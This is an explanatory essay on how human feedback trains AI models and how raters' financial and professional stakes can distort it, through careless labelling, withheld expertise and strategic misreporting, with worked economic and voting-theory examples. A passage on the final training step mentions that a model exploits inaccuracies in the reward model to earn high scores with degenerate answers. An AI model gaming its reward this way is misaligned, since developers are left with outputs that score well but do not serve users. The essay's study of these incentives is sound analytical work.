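# When human feedback providers have a stake in the trained system's success or failure

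## How human feedback trains a model and what its providers stand to gain or lose

Human feedback is information that people supply about how an AI model should behave. They rate its answers, write answers for it to imitate, or let a company record them at work. Developers came to rely on it because many qualities they want in a chatbot, such as tact or sound legal judgement, are easier for a person to recognise than for a programmer to define. A feedback provider is anyone whose ratings, examples or recorded work help to train a model. Many providers have a stake, a gain or loss that depends on the feedback they give or on how the trained system turns out. For example, a contractor may earn more by clicking faster, and a translator may be training the software that will take over the translating. Such stakes could distort the training signal, the part of the feedback that changes what the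 model does.

Not all training depends on people in this way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes training against automatically checkable answers as the newest kind of post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) covers methods that replace the human rater with a second model, which sometimes works from written principles. A rater's motives may therefore matter little for a proof or a piece of code, but they matter more for a medical explanation or an investment memo, where no program can determine which version is better.

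### Four forms of feedback

In a comparison, a rater reads a prompt and two answers and says which is better. A demonstration takes more work because the demonstrator writes the answer the model should have given. Developers then train the model to predict that text piece by piece, so it picks up the demonstrator's omissions as well as their method.

*CDRRM* (2026) defines a scoring rubric as a list of criteria for judging answers to one particular prompt. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens writing one to designing a bar exam. A rubric for a question about a rent dispute might give points for naming the right statute and stating the deadline. Another model can then mark any number of answers against the rubric, but none of those marks will reflect a criterion that its writer left out.

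Recorded work comes from people doing their ordinary jobs. In April 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks because AI agents that operate computers need real examples of people using them (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Meta has since suspended the programme, according to *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026).

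The form of feedback limits how a provider with a stake in the outcome can influence training. A rater choosing between two answers can pick the worse one but can withhold almost nothing. Someone who writes demonstrations or rubrics decides how much of their expertise to include, and a reader without that expertise will struggle to notice what is missing.

### From a click to a changed model

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether to stop paying rent until the landlord fixes the heating. Answer A explains the legal procedure and its risks, while Answer B confidently and wrongly says yes. In the data collection behind *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a rater comparing two such answers picked one of seven preference options and wrote a justification. The researchers then averaged the three most similar labels for each task and rounded the result, so that one eccentric or careless rater couldn't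 decide it. This doesn't correct errors that many raters share. If most raters lean the same way for the same reason, the three most similar labels will probably reflect that lean.

Lambert notes that developers usually record which of two answers a rater preferred but discard how strong the preference was before training. Meta used the strength of preference to train Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after the gains shrank. When strength is discarded, a rater who chooses between two nearly equal answers for private reasons counts as much as one who is certain.

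The comparisons go into a reward model, a model that learns to predict which answer people would prefer. Typically it is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the reward, for a whole answer. The training rule comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

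Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A's reward is 2 and B's is 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Training adjusts the rewards until the observed clicks become as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. Taking the rent question alone, if 73 of 100 honest raters choose A, the best-fitting difference is 1. Now let 20 of the 100 click at random. A's share drops to about 68% and the fitted difference to 0.78. Let the same 20 always click B instead, because they want B to win, and the difference falls to 0.34. Once about 32 of the 100 do this, B comes out ahead. Random clickers can weaken the preference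 for A but, on average, cannot reverse it, however many of them there are. (A real reward model learns from many prompts at once, so errors on one pair can spread to others or wash out, and the arithmetic is only a guide to direction.)

The standard formula treats all raters alike. A statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. One refinement multiplies the reward difference by a factor $\beta$ for each rater, which is larger for raters whose choices match the underlying reward more closely. A rater who clicks at random has a $\beta$ of zero, and a rater who systematically picks the worse answer has a negative $\beta$.

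Only differences between answers to the same prompt enter the formula, so the reward model can learn only the distinctions that the pairs contain. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the data may teach format or blunt refusal but not subtle truthfulness. The same problem arises when an expert who could have written an excellent answer supplies a passable one. Raters then compare passable answers with poor ones, and their ratings cannot recover what the expert withheld.

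In the last step, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser updates the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model because, as Rawat explains, the model otherwise exploits inaccuracies in the reward model and earns high scores with degenerate answers. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, so it is also vulnerable to bad labels.

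### Who gives the feedback, and for what pay

Crowdworkers do small tasks through platforms such as Appen, Clickworker and Microworkers, where they count as independent providers, according to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026). They are usually paid by the task. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports spending about £0.41, including fees, on each example labelled by three crowdworkers, or roughly 14p a label; its student annotators worked for course credit. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* contrasts pay as low as $2 an hour in Kenya with $10 to $25 for the same type of work in the United States. It also cites former employees of Scale AI, a large data firm, who said that pay rose and fell with the number of available workers and the urgency of the job. Some Kenyan workers on that firm's platform did not know what they were training, since projects ran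 under meaningless code names, so they could hardly act on any stake they had in the outcome.

Data firms also hire contractors for longer and harder work. One of these firms, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or over $130 each on average, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the better-paid part of this workforce as a mix of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs elsewhere and recent holders of advanced degrees. Expert work is usually priced as an hourly rate for the expert plus a platform fee, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2026).

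Credentials raise pay rates, though unevenly. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks public job boards, shows that on 4 December 2026 the median advertised rate for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. A contractor's earnings also depend on how many hours of work the platform has available.

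A company's own employees give feedback as part of a salaried job, and some of them hold shares. Ordinary users are not paid. They press a thumbs-up button or let the company use their conversations in return for a free or subsidised service, an exchange that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas class as implicit. Quality control is hardest with these users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that contracts, performance tests and gold questions (tasks with a known answer that firms mix in to check a rater's work) are infeasible for anonymous users. It instead shows users answers from two models, one known to be better, and measures how reliably each user prefers the better model's answer.

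### Careless, withheld and false feedback

Feedback can go wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with a stake. A labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and two reasonable people may disagree, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes. These cases differ from distortion in how people's reports relate to their beliefs. Someone who prefers answer B in the rent example because it sounds authoritative has made an honest error. Low-effort labelling means giving feedback without the care the task needs, for example by clicking at random or pasting in AI output, so that the report reflects no real judgement. Withholding means leaving out knowledge that one could have supplied. Misreporting means giving feedback that one believes to be wrong in order to change the outcome.

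A single label looks the same whether it comes from haste, sabotage or sincere conviction. A high rate of disagreement among raters does not by itself show that anyone was careless.

Whether an annotator's disagreement is a fault depends on why the developer asked for feedback. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' own judgement, providing evidence about some fact, or exercising authority as representatives of the wider population. An annotator who departs from the designers' policy has made a mistake if the role is to extend their judgement, but if the role is to represent the population, the departure is legitimate input and correcting it would defeat the purpose of asking.

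A stake can also change what people sincerely believe. A radiologist who finds an AI-written report subtly inferior may be right, or may be influenced by worry, and probably cannot tell which. If the judgment is wrong, it is an honest error by the definition above, since the feedback matches the radiologist's belief. But a whole profession may share the error, in which case averaging will not remove it. Paying for truthfulness will not remove it either, because the radiologist is already reporting what they believe.

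### What each stake should be expected to do

The clearest prediction is that people paid by the task will put little effort into labelling. At 14p a label, someone who spends a minute on each earns about £8 an hour before the platform's fee, while someone who spends twenty seconds earns about £25. Hourly pay removes the reward for speed, but contractors may still be tempted to let a chatbot do the work, and investigators have caught some doing so. Pay can also improve feedback when it depends on accuracy, or when a contractor wants the next assignment.

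Fear of being replaced gives feedback providers, especially demonstrators and rubric writers, a reason to hold back. Katie Williams, a video editor who captions and rates clips for Mercor, said in an interview relayed by Futurism that she had joked to friends about training AI to take her job. Economists call a related pattern the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back because good performance now would bring worse terms later. The training work is also at risk, since any particular gig lasts only until machines can mimic it, according to Longreads' summary of an investigation by the journalist Josh Dzieza.

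Yet the incentive to withhold good feedback is weaker than the fear of being replaced. One contractor among 30,000 who holds back a good answer risks losing the fee and barely delays the system. Some workers have little left to protect. Katya, a writer in the same investigation, excerpted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, had moved into content marketing only to find that AI had automated much of it. Axios' *New gig alert* reports that other workers treat training AI as a way to stay relevant, which gives them a reason to do it well. Withholding should benefit providers most where a few people have knowledge that nobody else can supply, or where a small team is training a tool for its own workplace.

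Concern for their professional standing could lead experts to misreport, or to judge AI work more harshly than they realise. The effect depends on the form of feedback. A doctor who marks down every AI answer equally doesn't affect a comparison between two AI answers, because the formula uses only the difference between their scores. The same doctor has a large effect when comparing an AI answer with a colleague's, or when writing the rubric. For example, a lawyer might write a rubric that requires every answer to recommend consulting a lawyer, which may be good practice but also benefits lawyers. However, professional pride also gives experts a reason to take care, and those who expect to use the system themselves have a reason to want it right.

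Raters who want the model to behave in a certain way have the most direct motive to misreport. Rawat lists strategic and ideologically motivated labellers alongside inattentive ones, and adds that the platform's contracting process selects who takes part. The science writer John Horgan, a self-described AI hater, was invited to grade models and write reference answers for Mercor. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, Horgan (2026) treats accepting as a moral dilemma. If most critics decline, the remaining raters' feedback may be skewed even if they report honestly. But caring how the model behaves can also be a reason to ask someone for feedback. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) criticises treating annotators as interchangeable labour when they could be contributors with expertise and a stake in the technology. People who will live with a system's mistakes may notice ones that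 a neutral rater would miss.

An interest in the system's success also creates conflicting incentives. An employee with shares has good reason to find faults while there is time to fix them, but also to score generously when the ratings decide whether the product ships. Shares gain value from sales, which depend only partly on whether the product's answers are true, so even a diligent shareholder may favour the answers that customers will like.

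## Economic models of careless work and withheld knowledge

Economists have studied careless work and withheld knowledge for decades, mostly in factories and offices. In their models, people weigh gains against losses. Real raters don't behave exactly this way, but the models help show which arrangements encourage carelessness or withholding, and roughly how much money it would take to prevent them.

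### When care pays

A developer sees which answer a rater chose but not how carefully the rater read the two. Suppose that care costs the rater *c* per label in time and attention, that a check catches a careless label with probability *q*, and that a rater who fails the check loses future earnings worth *L*. Skipping the care on one label saves *c* and costs *qL* on average, so care pays only when

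$$qL \ge c$$

If a careful label takes three minutes longer than a careless one and the rater values an hour at $30, *c* is $1.50. If gold questions and audits catch 2% of careless labels, the rater must have at least $75 in future earnings at risk for careful work to be worthwhile. This is because a careless rater submits about 50 labels, on average, before a check catches one, which saves $75 worth of time.

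*L* is smaller than it looks because it covers only what the rater would lose compared with the next-best use of the time. A contractor who can join an equally good project tomorrow loses nothing. Suppose the current project is worth $15 a day more than the alternatives. If it has a 10% chance of ending each day, it will last ten more days on average, so *L* is $150, which is enough to make careful work worthwhile. If the chance is 25%, it will last four days on average and *L* falls to $60, which is too little. A firm that ends projects without notice therefore weakens its own quality checks. It could compensate by catching 2.5% of careless labels, but that would take more gold questions, and the firm pays for the label on each one without learning anything about the model.

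This is a simplified form of a 1984 model by Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz, in which firms pay workers more than they could get elsewhere so that they have more to lose if they are dismissed. It leaves out conscience and interest in the work, which can make careful work less of a burden for a rater, or no burden at all. It also leaves out whether the rater wants the trained system to succeed, so the condition applies equally to someone who has never wondered what the labels are for.

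### Rewarding what the firm can measure

Checks help only if they cover the part of the work that matters. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several components, only some of which the employer can measure. When the components compete for the worker's time, a stronger reward for the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest. The employer may then do better by paying a flat wage than a bonus, even if the measurements used to set the bonus are perfectly accurate.

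A firm can count the criteria in a rubric and check their format, but it can't easily tell whether the lawyer who wrote the rubric spent twenty minutes working out which exception in the tenancy statute most answers would miss. Paying per criterion should therefore produce long rubrics full of easy criteria, which may well leave out that exception.

The argument for flat pay assumes that workers will put some effort into the unmeasured part of the job without a reward. Professionals who take pride in their work probably will. If workers won't, an hourly rate only avoids the further harm a bonus would do. Holmström and Milgrom also considered splitting jobs so that one person does the measurable tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the tasks that are hard to measure. For example, a data firm could pay fact-checkers by result and rubric writers by the hour.

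Knowledge that an expert keeps back is an extreme case of an unmeasured component, since the firm may not know that it exists.

### Ratchets and tenure

A rater who can comfortably label 60 items an hour at 20 cents each earns $12, while colleagues who manage 40 earn $8. If the firm notices and cuts the fast rater's rate to 13 cents, that rater will do 50% more work than the others for about the same money. A fast rater who expects the cut will therefore label only 40, which is known as the ratchet effect. According to *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2025), the first formal models date from the 1980s, and the problem is worst when the employer faces little competition and workers cannot credibly threaten to leave. These conditions may fit expert AI training reasonably well, since, according to Rutgers University, a few large data firms hire the experts as hourly contractors.

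The ratchet effect occurs because the firm can't commit beyond the current contract, even though it would like to promise workers that it won't exploit what it learns about them. One remedy in the literature is competition for experienced workers, because a worker whose pay rate is cut can use the same ability at another firm. A trained model weakens this remedy because the firm may not just learn how able the worker is, as in the ordinary ratchet, but also acquire part of that ability and keep it when the worker leaves.

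Ekmekci and colleagues propose a different remedy, which depends on one employer dealing with many workers. In their model, some workers can do the job at low cost but have not said so. If the employer breaks a promise to one worker, the others see it and stop revealing anything. The employer keeps its promises as long as the information still to come is worth more than the savings from breaking them. The best contracts therefore get workers to reveal their ability gradually, and they pay most of the reward soon after a worker does so. They cannot pay it all at once, because less able workers would claim to be able, take the money and leave.

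This protects people who train AI only if they hear about broken promises and the firm still needs what they know. Contractors who work alone on projects with code names are unlikely to hear about them. If the system does a job that keeps changing, such as advising on new tax rules, the firm has a reason to keep its promises every year. Once a system has learned a job that stays the same, the remaining workers have nothing to threaten the firm with.

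The economist H. Lorne Carmichael studied a related problem in 1988, when he asked why universities grant tenure. Only the existing members of a department can tell which candidates in their field are good. If the university could dismiss a weaker professor whenever a stronger one arrived, professors would have an incentive to recommend mediocre candidates. Tenure lets them recommend strong candidates without risking their own jobs. A radiologist who judges whether an AI system reads scans well is in much the same position as a professor without tenure, if the developer can't judge the readings itself.

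The analogy is imperfect because tenure protects an individual job, while a radiologist may worry about the fees and standing of the whole profession, which no developer can guarantee. Full job security would also remove the condition for careful work, since a rater who cannot be dismissed has an *L* of zero. A contract could avoid this problem by allowing dismissal for failed checks while insuring the rater against losses caused by the system's success.

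### A model of withheld expertise

Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, apply the ratchet problem to workplaces where employers record their staff. Their model has one firm, several workers and two periods. In each period, the firm bargains with each worker over a wage, and the worker then decides how much expertise to put into the job. A worker with skill θ can produce up to θ. Producing less means hiding some of that expertise, for example by keeping poor documentation or moving conversations to unrecorded channels. Hiding it may take effort.

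The wage cannot depend on how much expertise the worker supplies, because the firm doesn't know what the worker knows. Neither the firm nor the worker can commit in the first period to a wage for the second. Between the periods, the firm trains an AI system on the records from the first. The system's quality, α, is higher the more the workers revealed.

In the second period the AI is the firm's fallback. If it fails to agree with a worker, it can still get output α from that position, either from the AI alone or from an unskilled person using it. The worker is now worth only the difference between θ and α, and the second wage is a share γ of that difference, where γ stands for the worker's bargaining strength:

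$$w_2 = \gamma \max(\theta - \alpha,\ 0)$$

Without AI the wage would be γθ. Any expertise a worker reveals in the first period raises α and so lowers that worker's second-period wage. The first-period wage is settled before the worker chooses how much to reveal, so hiding expertise doesn't reduce it. A worker who understands this will hide expertise whenever the future pay it protects outweighs the trouble of hiding.

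In an example with invented numbers, Ana and Ben are equally skilled. Each can produce 100 in a period, or hide part of their expertise at no cost and produce 60. They split gains equally with the firm (γ is one half) and care about both periods equally. The AI's quality is 0.6 times the total they reveal, so it is 120 if both share everything, 96 if one holds back and 72 if both do.

Without AI, each worker earns 50 in each period. If AI exists but the workers don't know how the firm trains it, they share everything they know. The AI then produces 120 in each job, more than either worker can, and their wages drop to zero in the second period.

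Now suppose they know. If Ben holds back, Ana's second-period wage is 14 if she also holds back and 2 if she shares. If Ben shares, her wage is 2 if she holds back and zero if she shares. She earns more by holding back in either case, and so does Ben, so both hold back. First-period output falls from 200 to 120. Each of them also bargains for a higher first-period wage, 57, because just taking the job helps train the system that will undercut them.

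Under individual data ownership, the firm needs each worker's permission to use that worker's records. Ana has no reason to hide anything, since she can now sell her records. But if she refuses to sell, the firm still has Ben's records and an AI of quality 60. An agreement with her raises the output of her job from 60 to 120 and that of Ben's from 100 to 120. Her half of this gain of 80 is 40, less than the 50 she would have earned without AI. Each worker's sale weakens the other's bargaining position. Each gets 55 in the first period, which is slightly more than without AI but not enough to make up the difference.

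Under collective ownership the two bargain together, and if they refuse, the firm has no workers and no records. Agreement is worth the full 240 that the two jobs produce with AI, so they receive 120 between them. Over both periods, the results are:

| Arrangement | Total output | Each worker | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 400 | 100 | 200 |
| AI, workers unaware | 440 | 50 | 340 |
| AI, workers aware | 320 | 71 | 178 |
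| Individual ownership | 440 | 95 | 250 |
| Collective ownership | 440 | 110 | 220 |

Awareness leaves everyone in this example, including the firm, worse off than if AI didn't exist. Cullen and colleagues prove that this can happen in general, and note that a firm might gain by committing not to train on its workers' data. In their model, a ban on workplace surveillance amounts to a ban on the AI, so it restores the outcome in the first row of the table. The third row depends heavily on how easily workers can hide their expertise. If hiding it cost Ana and Ben more than 12 each, neither would do it.

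The ownership results remain after revision. CIRHR's *Labor as Capital* (2026), the abstract of a talk that Danielle Li gave in Toronto in March 2026, reports that individual ownership ends the withholding but may hurt all workers, while collective ownership achieves the best outcome. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes the same reasoning in the draft of 30 March 2026, which adds that workers nevertheless prefer individual ownership.

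The model makes collective ownership look better than it would in an office, partly because it assumes that workers don't quarrel with one another. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that a star performer's records may be worth far more than a colleague's, so the two could disagree about how to divide the money. It is also unclear what the workers would own. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) points out that a worker's expertise reaches the AI mixed with the organisation's data, obligations to clients and work that the employer funded. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) nonetheless include legal protection for workers' expertise among the nine policy directions they propose in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*.

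The model fits employees better than contractors. Ana holds back because she will negotiate with the same firm again, but a lawyer who writes rubrics for a data company may never negotiate with the AI developer. The lawyer instead stands to lose income from legal clients years later, and that income depends on what every other lawyer tells the AI system.

### One rater among thousands

Suppose a finished system would reduce each contributor's future earnings by $20,000, and each contributor accounts for an equal share of its quality. A lone specialist who withholds everything protects the full $20,000. In a team of ten, a member who does the same protects $2,000 of their own earnings. Among 30,000 contributors, as at Mercor, each protects only 67 cents, and even a slight risk of losing the work outweighs that. The amount is smaller still if, as is plausible, each extra contribution improves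 the system less than the previous one.

The incentive to withhold knowledge depends on how many people could supply it, which may be far fewer than the number of workers. A crowd of 30,000 might include only four people who understand the insurance rules for offshore wind farms. But even one other expert can greatly weaken that incentive. Cullen and colleagues allow for a case in which AI quality depends only on the best worker. In that case, if two people know the same thing and one shares it, the other protects nothing by staying silent. Both might prefer that neither had shared, but neither can ensure that alone.

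Ana and Ben show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Ana gains 12 by holding back if Ben does too, but only 2 if he shares. If hiding expertise carried a penalty of 5, there would be two stable outcomes, one where both hide and one where both share. Which one occurs would depend on what each expects the other to do. Withholding could therefore spread through a small team after a few conversations, or stop just as quickly.

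A lone specialist has the strongest motive to withhold knowledge and usually the strongest bargaining position. Cullen and colleagues observe that if one worker's data is crucial and hiding it is impossible or very costly, the firm may pay that worker enough in the first period to outweigh the worker's later loss. This becomes difficult when the specialist can take the money and still leave out the important part.

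Small influence also removes a reason to be conscientious. A rater who expects to rely on the finished system, or who wants it to be good, has as little effect on its quality as one who fears it. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models this effect across an economy in which AI learns from workers' past actions. Workers who rely on AI degrade the shared data but bear almost none of the harm, so they rely on it too much. A contractor who pastes a chatbot's answer into a rating form has a similar incentive.

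Replacement can still harm the feedback of a large crowd because it affects the condition for careful work. Even if the system will be finished whatever one rater does, the approaching end of the project shortens the period in which the rater benefits from good behaviour, so *L* shrinks. In the earlier example, raising the daily chance that the project ends from 10% to 25% makes carelessness worthwhile, even for a rater who doesn't resent the machine. In theory, low-effort labelling should therefore increase as a crowd's work runs out.

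People may not reason this way. Some overestimate their influence or refuse on principle. Cullen and colleagues found that members of a large online survey panel became less willing to give their answers once they knew AI could learn from those answers.

### When teaching the machine pays

Other models give the opposite result about replacement. They differ from *Labor as Capital* mainly in when the parties set the pay and what the contributor can sell. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) adds an AI system that learns from the worker's effort to the Shapiro–Stiglitz model. The firm sets the wage at hiring, before the system has learned anything.

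Suppose careful work takes effort that the worker values at $60 a week, and a careless worker has a 10% chance each week of being caught and fired. The worker will be careful only if keeping the job is worth at least $600 more to them than losing it. Now suppose careful work also trains an AI system that has a 4% chance each week of being ready, at which point the job ends. A careful worker then has a 4% weekly risk of losing the job, while a careless one still has a 10% risk. Because care now reduces the risk by only six percentage points, keeping the job must be worth at least $1,000 more than losing it. The firm must make the job that attractive or do without the worker. A worker who gets such a job is better off than if the AI had never been invented.

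Gans and Landry also allow the worker to obstruct, that is, to do the job properly while giving the system little to learn from, perhaps by leaving exceptional cases unlabelled. The worker will do this if the training would end the job sooner than the firm would detect the obstruction. If the firm has a 3% chance of detecting obstruction each week, the worker will obstruct when training has a 4% weekly chance of completion, but not when it has a 3% chance. In the model, the firm prevents obstruction by training more slowly, so the threat of it delays automation even though the worker never obstructs. Unlike hiding expertise in Ana and Ben's case, obstruction does not lower the firm's output immediately.

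A bonus on completion would solve both problems. In the example, a $600 bonus paid when the system is ready compensates the worker for losing the job, so the worker no longer minds finishing the system and a job worth $600 is again enough. But the firm has an interest in denying that any particular worker's cooperation completed the system, and workers who doubt the promise will behave as though there were no bonus. Gans and Landry suggest that their effect and the one in *Labor as Capital* could appear in the same workplace, with wages rising while a system learns and falling afterwards for those who remain.

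Wu and Sundararajan (2025), in *Incentives for Digital Twins*, look at a worker who can train an AI copy of themselves, for example by rating its answers. The manager sees whether a task succeeds but not how hard the worker tried, and so pays a bonus for success. If effort costs *c*, the AI alone succeeds with probability π₀ and the worker with the AI succeeds with probability π₁, the worker's expected gain from the job is

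$$U = \frac{\pi_0}{\pi_1 - \pi_0}\, c$$

Suppose effort costs a worker $10, and a task succeeds 20% of the time when the AI works alone and 60% of the time when the worker helps. If the manager pays a bonus only for success, the smallest bonus that makes effort worthwhile is $25, which leaves the worker an average gain of $5 after the cost of effort. If training raises the success rates to 50% and 70%, it becomes harder to tell from the results whether the worker tried. The manager must then offer a bonus of $50, and the worker's average gain rises to $25.

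However, the manager keeps the worker after training only if the worker's effort brings in more than it adds to expected pay. In the example, effort raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points and adds $35 to expected pay. If success is worth $200 more than failure, effort brings in $40 and the worker stays. If it is worth $100 more, effort brings in $20 and the manager uses the copy alone. Wu and Sundararajan therefore expect workers to hold back when little depends on the quality of the result. Training that makes the work easier also benefits the worker less than it might seem to, because a lower cost of effort lowers the bonus. Short-sighted workers may overlook these effects, train the copy to make their work easier now, and lose their jobs to it. This risk is greatest where training brings the largest immediate gains.

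Paying people for data is the most direct way to turn their loss into a gain. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, such as a stock photography site, that sells the work of two creators alongside images from an AI trained on that work. Without payment for data, the platform has to price the creators' work so that the weaker of the two still makes sales, because a creator who sells nothing will leave and take their data with them. Once the platform shares its AI revenue with the creators, it no longer needs to protect those sales. The weaker creator loses every customer and stays only to supply data. Both creators earn more than they would without the payments, but consumers and the platform are worse off.

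Payment can remove people's motive to withhold knowledge even as it speeds up the replacement they feared, but it doesn't necessarily lead to careful work. In the main version of the model, contributing creators divide their share of the AI revenue equally, whatever the quality of their data. Raters paid this way would have a reason to take part but none to spend the extra three minutes on a label. Luo and colleagues also consider dividing the money by each creator's contribution to the AI's quality, but then creators whose data add little may no longer earn enough to stay.

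## Models of raters who misreport and of payments for truthful answers

Raters who misreport give a developer false information, rather than too little information as careless raters and silent experts do. Theorists have proposed two defences. A developer can combine the reports so that raters gain nothing by lying, or pay raters so that they earn less if they lie.

### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

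Suppose a developer asks three raters how cautious a chatbot should be about medical questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adopts the mean of their reports. The raters want 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. If all three are honest, the mean is 0.567. The third rater thinks this is too low and reports 1 instead of 0.9, which raises the mean to 0.6. The first rater, who thinks the mean is too high, has a similar reason to report 0. Raters therefore gain influence by exaggerating, at the expense of honest raters, even those with strong views.

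Now suppose the developer adopts the median, the middle report. The result is 0.5 whether the third rater reports 0.9, 1 or any other value above 0.5, and a report below 0.5 can only move it further from what that rater wants. The other two cannot gain by lying either. The median is therefore called strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. This assumes that each rater only wants the result to be as close as possible to their own ideal. A drawback is that the median ignores how far the third rater's view lies from the others', so the result would be 0.5 even if that rater had wanted 0.6.

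Most feedback consists of clicks on one of two answers, which leaves less room for exaggeration. If only those two answers matter, a rater can do no better than click on the one they prefer. But with three or more answers, clicking on the less preferred answer in one pair can help the rater's favourite in another.

### How pooled comparisons reward misreporting

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard training method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score, so the result describes real training only approximately.

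In the rent example, suppose the chatbot also produces an Answer C, which only advises hiring a lawyer. Three of five raters rank the answers A, C, B. The other two are lawyers, who rank them C, A, B. If everyone reports honestly, A wins. But the lawyers can make C win by clicking on the wrong answer, B, whenever they see it next to A:

| Answer | Borda count, all honest | Borda count, lawyers misreport |
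|---|---|---|
| A: explains the procedure | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B: wrongly says to stop paying | 0 | 0.2 |
| C: advises hiring a lawyer | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Three of the five raters still prefer A to C. The lawyers' false clicks also raise the score of an answer that everyone knows to be wrong, which could affect what the model tells other tenants.

The Borda count also gives little weight to how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid scheme for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. The students who needed the information lose far more than the others gain, even though everyone answered honestly. People who care strongly have the most reason to look for a trick like the lawyers' when they find that honest clicks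 don't reflect how much they care.

As a partial remedy, the same researchers trained a reward model to output a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the model, the text of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed. A drop like this can alert a developer that raters are applying different standards, but it cannot show whether any of them are lying.

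*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of machine learning systems that combine many people's preferences, still lists strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems.

### The price of a strategyproof method

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want to steer the finished model and are not paid for honesty. Each rater values an answer by a weighted sum of its qualities, such as detail or plain wording, using their own weights. Each compares a fixed set of answer pairs and may choose as though they had different weights. The developer wants the model with the highest average value to the raters.

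Their simplest example has two raters, one who cares only about detail and one who cares only about plain wording. A balanced answer scores 0.5 on both qualities, while a technical one scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on plain wording. The balanced answer is worth 0.5 to each rater, or 1 in total, and the technical answer is worth 0.75, all of it to the first rater, so the developer should choose the balanced answer. But if the first rater pretends to dislike plain wording as much as they like detail, the balanced answer appears to be worth nothing to them. Its apparent total falls to 0.5, so the developer chooses the technical answer, and the first rater gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

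One liar can do much more harm than this. Suppose nine raters each value a good answer at 1 point. A tenth gets nothing from it, but benefits slightly from a second answer that is useless to everyone else. If the scale allows the tenth rater to claim that the second answer is worth 10 points, that answer wins by 10 points to 9. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar example to prove that a single strategic rater can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad. The example requires that the other raters have mild preferences and that one rater can claim a preference stronger than all of theirs combined. A developer could limit the damage by capping how much weight any one rater can have.

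Ensuring that raters can't gain by lying can lead to much worse choices. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a voting rule can pick any of three or more options and is strategyproof, meaning that it never rewards lying, it must always follow the same voter. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that choosing a model from feedback is at least as hard as choosing a winner from votes, so the theorem applies. Suppose nine of ten raters value one answer at 1 and another at nearly 0, while the tenth values the second answer at 1 and the first at just under 1. A method that always follows the tenth rater picks the second answer, which has a total value of about 1, when the first has a total of nearly 10. With *k* raters, any strategyproof method can do *k* times worse than the best possible choice. This is the worst case, in which the rater it follows disagrees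 with everyone else, and the loss would be much smaller among raters who mostly agree.

To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer can raise or lower each quality of the model's answers without affecting the others. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately and takes the median weight for each quality. If most raters want more detail, the model gives more detail, and a rater who wants more cannot gain by claiming to want less. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method scores each candidate model by the lowest value consistent with the data and picks the model with the highest score.

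The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can tip a close median the wrong way and a rater may be able to exploit that. Leaving out minor terms, the most that a rater can gain by misreporting is proportional to

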